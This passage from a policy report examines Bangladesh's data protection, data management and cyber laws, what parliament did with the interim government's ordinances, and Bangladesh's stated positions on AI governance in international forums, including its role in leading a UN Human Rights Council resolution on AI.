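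The Global Network Initiative (GNI) took a similar view in January 2026. It criticised the PDPO for exempting much of public administration from meaningful transparency and for criminalising technical breaches. It also criticised the NDMO for requiring organisations to disclose data.

Taiyeb replied that officials had spent more than six months consulting people at home and abroad, including Meta, Google and business representatives, according to The Financial Express. TIB had complained that experts and civil society had no chance to comment on the final text, which Taiyeb's reply does not contradict. Taiyeb also said a quasi-judicial council would hear citizens' complaints and hold the authority to account. The council's ability to do this would depend on who appointed its members.

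The government's case for having the laws at all was stronger. Taiyeb wrote in his letter that the data of more than 50 million citizens was already on the dark web and that software firms were losing foreign contracts because they could not meet international standards. Safe AI needs accurate data that people have agreed to share, and before the PDPO no general law required their agreement. Data shared through the NDMO's exchange could also help developers build the representative Bangladeshi datasets that critics of the 2024 AI draft wanted.

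Recent leaks support both sides. IANS's *Bangladesh's data protection law lacks power to protect citizen data* (2026), relaying a Daily Star report, describes sellers on Facebook offering the national voter list for 30 to 250 taka, about two dollars at most. The Election Commission also confirmed that five organisations with authorised access to the national ID system had leaked data, including the government's health directorate. Connecting more registers to more organisations will create more such weak points unless someone enforces the rules.

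The same report says companies have no duty to tell people about a breach, citing a supermarket chain that lost the data of four million customers. Islam contradicts this, as do Mahbub and Jamil, who say a company must notify the authority of a seriously harmful breach within a prescribed time. The accounts may describe different duties, since a company could be required to notify the authority but not its customers.

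### What parliament did with the ordinances

Article 93 of the constitution lets the president issue ordinances when immediate action is necessary, but they lapse unless the new parliament passes them within 30 days of its first sitting. The deadline for the interim government's 133 ordinances was 10 April 2026. By then parliament had passed 91 bills dealing with 117 of them, many within minutes and by voice vote, according to The Business Standard's *91 bills passed replacing 117 Yunus-era ordinances* (2026). None of the four digital ordinances lapsed.

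| Ordinance | Passed | Reported changes |
|---|---|---|
| PDPO | 9 April | Taiyeb says parliament removed offences for large-scale data fraud |
| NDMO | 10 April | A parliamentary committee recommended amendments |
| Cyber Security Ordinance | 10 April | The committee recommended none, but an amendment followed on 30 June |
| Telecommunications amendment | 9 April | The committee recommended amendments, and Taiyeb says agencies gained wider access |

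Reports of these changes conflict. BSS's *JS passes a good number of bills* (2026) counts the PDPO and telecommunications bills among those that kept the ordinances "intact", and BSS's *JS passes 20 bills* (2026) says the committee wanted no changes to the NDMO. But Dhaka Tribune's *TIB flags concerns over reforms, stresses transparent judicial appointment process* lists the NDMO and the telecommunications ordinance among 15 that the committee wanted to amend. The Tribune's list also includes the labour and procurement ordinances, which BSS also reported as intact. Most likely, ministers wrote the committee's changes into the bills before members passed them without further amendment.

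Taiyeb is the only source for the claim about data fraud, made in DigiBanglaTech's *Cyber Security Statute Strengthened* (2026). Taiyeb oversaw the ordinances, so knew the original text well but also had a reason to blame the new government for weakening them. Even so, Taiyeb said that using children's data to train AI was now a criminal offence and that citizens could sue the government over privacy breaches.

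TIB had asked parliament to revise the PDPO and repeal the NDMO. It got neither the independent regulator nor the limits on state access that it wanted. The Daily Observer's June article *Is privacy protected in Bangladesh?* (2026) found that the new act kept the section 24 exemptions and left the authority under the Prime Minister's Office. In September, GNI was still arguing for independent regulation (Anjum, 2026, *GNI Releases Policy Brief on Independent Regulation for Bangladesh’s Digital Future*).

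### Whether the surveillance ban could work

The AI draft would ban mass surveillance, but a policy cannot take away powers that parliament has granted. The amended telecommunications law creates a Centre for Information Support with broad surveillance powers, according to GNI, citing press reports. Earlier proposals would have effectively dissolved the NTMC, the existing monitoring centre, but the government reportedly dropped them. The council overseeing the new centre is chaired by the home secretary and includes senior officials from the law ministry and the armed forces. All of them belong to the executive, whose agencies would be requesting the data.

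GNI did welcome the law's ban on internet shutdowns. Taiyeb also cited the ban, along with new checks on telecommunications surveillance, but conceded that parliament had widened the agencies' access.

The AI draft's ban might not apply to the centre, because it may cover only biometric surveillance and not phone interception. The press release's broader wording could cover software that searches everyone's call records. Even then, an official could cite an act of parliament to justify using such software, and objectors would have only an unadopted policy to cite against it.

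The Cyber Security Ordinance raises a similar problem. The early 2025 draft let police search premises without a warrant if they suspected an offence such as hacking, a term the draft did not define. Police needed a warrant to intercept communications but could seek one if they believed an offence might happen in future, which Human Rights Watch and five other groups objected to. GNI found that the investigative powers in the issued ordinance were still too broad.

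The new government has proposed further changes to the cyber law. Front Line Defenders' *Draft Cyber Protection (Amendment) Act 2026 poses serious risk*, a joint statement from September, likened the changes to the Awami League government's Digital Security Act. In November, Amnesty International USA's *Bangladesh* (2026) warned that the changes would give the authorities arbitrary powers over online content. Access Now's *Supporting a progressive digital reform agenda for Bangladesh*, a joint letter from the same month, asked the government to restore safeguards that had been "stripped away" from the digital reforms.

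### Choosing families for welfare by phone data

Suppose a welfare agency wants to find poor households. It asks mobile phone companies for data on calls, top-ups and locations, and uses a model to estimate how poor each household is. At the 32% success rate in the World Bank's report, the model would miss 680 of every 1,000 eligible families. According to MEA Tech Watch, 45% of surveyed households thought this method was fair.

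MEA Tech Watch does not name the country where the study took place or give the share of households that the method selected. Without that share, the 32% figure is hard to judge. If a programme paid a third of all households, a lottery would reach about a third of the eligible ones, so 32% would be no better than chance. If it could pay only a tenth of households, 32% would be about three times what a lottery would reach.

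Under the PDPO, the agency would first need consent or an exemption. It could probably process the data without consent. Mahbub and Jamil list implementing "social security rights" among the grounds for doing so, and section 24 adds the public interest. Real-time location counts as confidential data, so it would need stronger protection. The NDMO's exchange and identity layer could then help the agency obtain the records and match them to households.

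A family that the model wrongly rejected could ask to see its data and correct any errors. But the phone records might be accurate and only the income estimate wrong, and a family without a phone would have no record to correct. The right to restrict automated decisions would be more useful. Mahbub and Jamil describe it as a right to withdraw consent to those decisions, which would help little if the agency never needed consent. Islam describes a right to object, which would help more. Once the complaints rules are in force, a family whose request the agency refused could complain to an authority, but that authority answers to the same prime minister as the agency.

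The 2026–2030 draft addresses the family's problem more directly. According to its press release, the draft treats public services as high-risk, so the agency would have to assess the possible harm before using the model, and the family could ask for an explanation and have a person review the decision. A good assessment would count the eligible families the model missed. The reported provisions of the data laws don't require such a count. But until parliament enacts the draft's duties, the agency could skip the assessment and the family could not sue.

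## What has Bangladesh said about AI in international forums?

Bangladesh's ministers and diplomats have taken positions on AI at a growing number of international meetings. Most often they ask for access to the technology, training for developing countries and a part in writing the rules. In October 2026 they led a resolution on AI and human rights through the UN Human Rights Council. Their reported statements contain very little about surveillance, the issue that has caused the most argument at home.

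### What civil society asked for

The earliest detailed position came from outside government. In 2023 two Bangladeshi organisations, BIGF and BNNRC, submitted *Make Bangladesh’s Voices Heard at the GDC* to the UN's public consultation on its Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology due at a summit in September 2024. BIGF is a national forum on internet governance, and BNNRC is a network of NGOs working on radio and communication.

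They prepared it "in association with" the foreign ministry, the telecommunications regulator and a programme of the ICT Division, so it looks partly official. But the text presents its views as those of the two organisations, and an Awami League minister would be unlikely to endorse all of them. It lists "misuse and abuse" of the Digital Security Act among the country's problems and warns of politicians and police using facial recognition to target minorities, journalists or activists. Within about a year, the ICT Division had drafted clause 4.2.6, which would have used AI to pick out targets in surveillance feeds.

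BIGF and BNNRC wanted organisations to disclose when they use AI to process personal data, and each ministry to have someone responsible for AI. They asked the UN for a global framework for sharing AI knowledge and training data, an advisory body with members from outside government, and a link between the compact and binding legislation. The government does not ask for binding rules in any of its statements described below.

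A Bangladeshi policy advocate also joined a UN consultation on 18 March 2026, which drew more than 800 participants ahead of the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In a Computer Jagat article (2026), the advocate uses the title "Ambassador for Responsible Artificial Intelligence" for Bangladesh. The article doesn't state the government's position, although the title sounds like a diplomatic post.

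### Official positions up to the end of 2025

The Awami League government's main step was joining the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), a Saudi-based group of states that promotes the digital economy. Palak, then state minister for ICT, signed its charter in New York in September 2023 and stressed the group's market of 800 million people, according to BSS's *Bangladesh gets Digital Cooperation Organization membership* (2023).

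In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which called for respect for human rights in the design and use of AI. *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (Mishra, 2024) reports that more than 120 other states backed the text. The Assembly took no vote, so the adoption is little evidence of any one member's view.

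The interim government's delegates were more specific in November 2025 at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban on those weapons. In *Bangladesh Intervention on Agenda Item 21* (Delegation of Bangladesh, 2025), they welcomed AI as a way to speed up chemical analysis and check that states are complying with the ban. They also warned that it could help people design new toxic chemicals and make chemical weapons accessible to non-state groups.

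The delegates asked the OPCW's secretariat for simulations, training tools and guidance suited to developing countries, and for regional support in Asia like that already under way in Africa. They also wanted every member state to help shape AI policy under the chemical weapons treaty. The requests were modest, but the secretariat could act on them, which is not true of most of what Bangladesh has asked for since.

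Syed Muntasir Mamun, a director general at the foreign ministry, spoke in broader terms the next month at the UN's twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a long-running process on the internet and development. DigiBanglaTech's *Bangladesh Calls for Human-Centric Digital Future at WSIS Summit* (2025) reports that he called AI, internet access and digital rights critical to humanity's future. He expected four UN processes, including WSIS and the Global Digital Compact, to converge within two to three years, and saw this as a chance to agree on fair digital standards for everyone.

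Mamun also described internet access as nearly a fundamental right for younger people. The interim government gave that idea some legal backing in Bangladesh by banning internet shutdowns in its telecommunications ordinance.

### The standards behind the January 2026 draft

The 2026–2030 draft links Bangladesh to four outside standards, according to an ICT Division press release reproduced by DigiBanglaTech. Only one of them can bind a state, and Bangladesh cannot simply sign it.

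| Standard | Issued by | Binding? | Bangladesh's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Principles | OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2019 | No | Not a member |
| Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | UNESCO, in 2021 | No | A member |
| Guide on AI Governance and Ethics | ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, in 2024 | No | Not a member |
| Framework Convention on AI | Council of Europe, the continent's human rights body, in 2024 | Yes, on states that ratify it | Would need an invitation |

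The OECD principles call in broad terms for AI that is fair, transparent, secure and accountable, and recommend that governments invest in research and skills. The ASEAN guide gives practical advice to organisations that build or use AI, for example on how closely a person should supervise a system. A Bangladeshi bank could follow it now without government action.

UNESCO's recommendation matters more for Bangladesh. All 193 member states approved it in November 2021, as UNDP notes on its page for the readiness assessment. Under the recommendation, nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and the 2026–2030 draft would ban both. The interim government was therefore proposing to carry out something Bangladesh had already accepted under the Awami League. Clause 4.2.6 of the Awami League government's 2024 draft was hard to reconcile with the recommendation, which that government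 had approved less than three years earlier.

The Council of Europe's convention would require the most. A state that ratifies it must make sure that public bodies, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must also deal with the risks from other private companies, though it can choose how. People affected by an AI system must have an effective way to complain and enough information to challenge a decision. The state must assess risks before and during a system's use, and the bodies that check its compliance must be independent. The state must also report its progress to the other parties.

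Bangladesh would have difficulty meeting the convention's requirement for independence, because its data authority answers to the prime minister. Intelligence work would be less of a problem, because the convention lets states exclude activities that protect national security, provided they still respect their other human rights obligations. Ratifying it would therefore do little about the surveillance powers that worry rights groups most.

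European states, the European Union and the other countries that helped negotiate the convention can sign it directly. Bangladesh took no part in the negotiations, so it could join only after the convention had entered into force, and only if the Council of Europe invited it with every existing party's agreement. The press release describes "alignment" with the four standards, which any government can declare for itself, and does not mention seeking an invitation.

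### Kuwait, New Delhi and Shanghai

At the DCO's assembly in Kuwait City, ICT secretary Shish Haider Chowdhury promised that the interim government would have an AI policy by the end of February. Hossain reported that Chowdhury also told the assembly that Bangladesh had begun its digital transformation 15 years earlier and already had an AI strategy, from 2020. Bahrain and several other members called for an international treaty on AI at the same meeting, and speakers complained that national frameworks relied too much on voluntary commitments. The policy Chowdhury promised would also have relied too much on them.

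Bangladesh was late to endorse the declaration of the AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. By 21 February, 88 countries and organisations had endorsed it, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91, according to The Tribune's *Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Guatemala join New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). NewsOnAir's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported Bangladesh as the 89th on 22 February. That was ten days after Bangladesh's election, so the new government probably took the decision, but DigiBanglaTech's *Bangladesh Joins New Delhi Declaration on Ethical and Equitable AI* (2026) could not establish who had signed for the country.

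The declaration calls for countries to share the benefits of AI fairly while respecting national sovereignty. According to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration on inclusive and cooperative*, it also covers retraining workers and AI's energy use, and points to voluntary principles and "playbooks" on both. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) calls these guidelines and principles "voluntary and non-binding". The United States, China and Russia all endorsed the declaration, which suggests that it required little of any country.

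Bangladesh belongs to the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries. Uruguay delivered the *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6–7 July. A bloc's statement is a compromise among its members, so it is a poor guide to what any one of them wants.

Faqir Mahbub Anam gave the elected government's view on 18 July, at a high-level meeting during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Anam proposed four priorities for governing AI globally: safety, equity, adaptability and international cooperation. BSS reports that the minister also asked other countries to work together on technology transfer, capacity building, data sovereignty and fair access to technology, all of which developing countries need.

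Technology transfer means that countries or companies with advanced AI would share equipment, software and know-how. The published accounts of the speech do not specify how much would be shared, by whom or by when. Data sovereignty, a country's control over data about its own people, is more concrete, because Bangladesh already requires local copies of some cloud data. But the request for data sovereignty may undermine the request for access, because foreign AI companies could decide that a small market with its own storage rules is not worth the expense.

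### Between Chinese and American groups

Two days before Anam's speech, 29 countries had met in the same city to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders alongside China. Bangladesh was not a founder, but on 1 August its foreign ministry announced that the country would join "initially as an observer", according to BSS's *Bangladesh joins global AI body as WAICO observer* (2026).

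The ministry listed WAICO's aims as more cooperation on innovation, a narrower digital divide, a fair and open environment for developing AI, and rules to keep it safe. The first three are close to what Anam had asked for. Observers at international bodies can usually attend without voting or taking on members' duties, so Bangladesh committed itself to very little, and the word "initially" left full membership open.

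On 30 July, reporters asked the foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, about American unease over Bangladesh's use of Chinese technology, after his talks with Sergio Gor, President Trump's special envoy. Rahman answered that "two rival systems are taking shape" and that the world was splitting into two blocs, as the Daily Observer's *BD to join China-led WAICO as observer* (2026) reports. The WAICO announcement came the same day the American envoy for the region met the prime minister, according to the newspaper Manab Zamin (2026).

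The United States launched its own group, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to build secure supply chains for minerals, chips and AI. Its members include Britain, Japan, Singapore and India. IANS's *Pax Silica offers opportunity but raises questions for Bangladesh* (2026), which relays an analysis in The Diplomat, says that Bangladesh received an invitation. However, it reports only that Gor "indicated" that the country could become a partner, which is weaker than an invitation.

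Membership might help Bangladesh depend less on garment exports, but the country would have little to bargain with. According to the same analysis, its semiconductor exports are worth $8 million, and the target for 2030 is $1 billion. Observer status at WAICO at least lets the government keep talking to both sides while it finds out what each would provide.

### The Human Rights Council resolution

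In the autumn, Bangladesh's diplomats shifted their focus from access to rights. On 28 September Irene Khan, the ambassador to the UN in New York, spoke at an event marking 25 years since the Durban Declaration, a UN text against racism. She called for human rights, equality and non-discrimination in the development of AI, and for new technologies not to fuel hatred and violence, according to The Bangladesh Today's *Human rights, equality must be ensured in AI development* (2026).

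Eight days later the Human Rights Council in Geneva adopted a resolution on AI and human rights. Bangladesh had led the drafting, with Algeria, Austria, Egypt, Greece, Guyana, Kuwait and Nepal, and had presented the text at a preparatory meeting in August. Citing a press release from Bangladesh's mission in Geneva, bdnews24.com (2026) reports that the Council adopted the resolution by consensus and that it was the first on this subject to pass under Bangladesh's leadership. The mission called it balanced and centred on human rights. Council resolutions do not bind states, but leading one takes months of negotiation and is a much bigger commitment than endorsing another country's declaration.

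Civil society groups gave it a mixed review in *HRC63* (2026), published by the International Service for Human Rights, which supports human rights defenders. They welcomed its attention to economic, social and cultural rights, environmental harm and the uneven distribution of wealth from AI. They wanted stronger language on marginalised groups and regretted that the text did too little about AI-enabled surveillance and freedom of assembly and association.

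Those omissions seem similar to the issues in Bangladesh's own argument over clause 4.2.6, but Bangladesh may not be responsible for them. Eight countries sponsored the text and the whole Council had to accept it, so any of them could have resisted tougher wording on surveillance.

### Three governments compared

Bangladesh has kept asking for technology and training through two changes of government. The 2024 draft proposed developing AI with foreign partners, the interim government's delegates sought training from the OPCW, and Anam asked for both technology and training in Shanghai. The idea of "human-centred" AI has also persisted, from clause 3.6 of the 2024 draft to Anam's speech. A new government can easily keep both positions, because other countries would bear much of the cost of the technology and training, and "human-centred" is vague enough to suit almost any policy.

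Bangladesh has put more emphasis on rights in its international statements. Palak presented the DCO as a market, while Mamun talked about digital rights and the elected government's diplomats took a resolution to the Human Rights Council. The change is less clear at home. According to Taiyeb, parliament widened the security agencies' access to communications. Rights groups were also opposing changes to the cyber law in the same month as Khan's speech.

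Bangladeshi campaigners can now cite a resolution that their own diplomats led. The text is stronger on economic and social rights, so it should be most useful in cases such as an AI model wrongly rejecting a family's welfare claim. It offers much less to a protester whose face the police have scanned.
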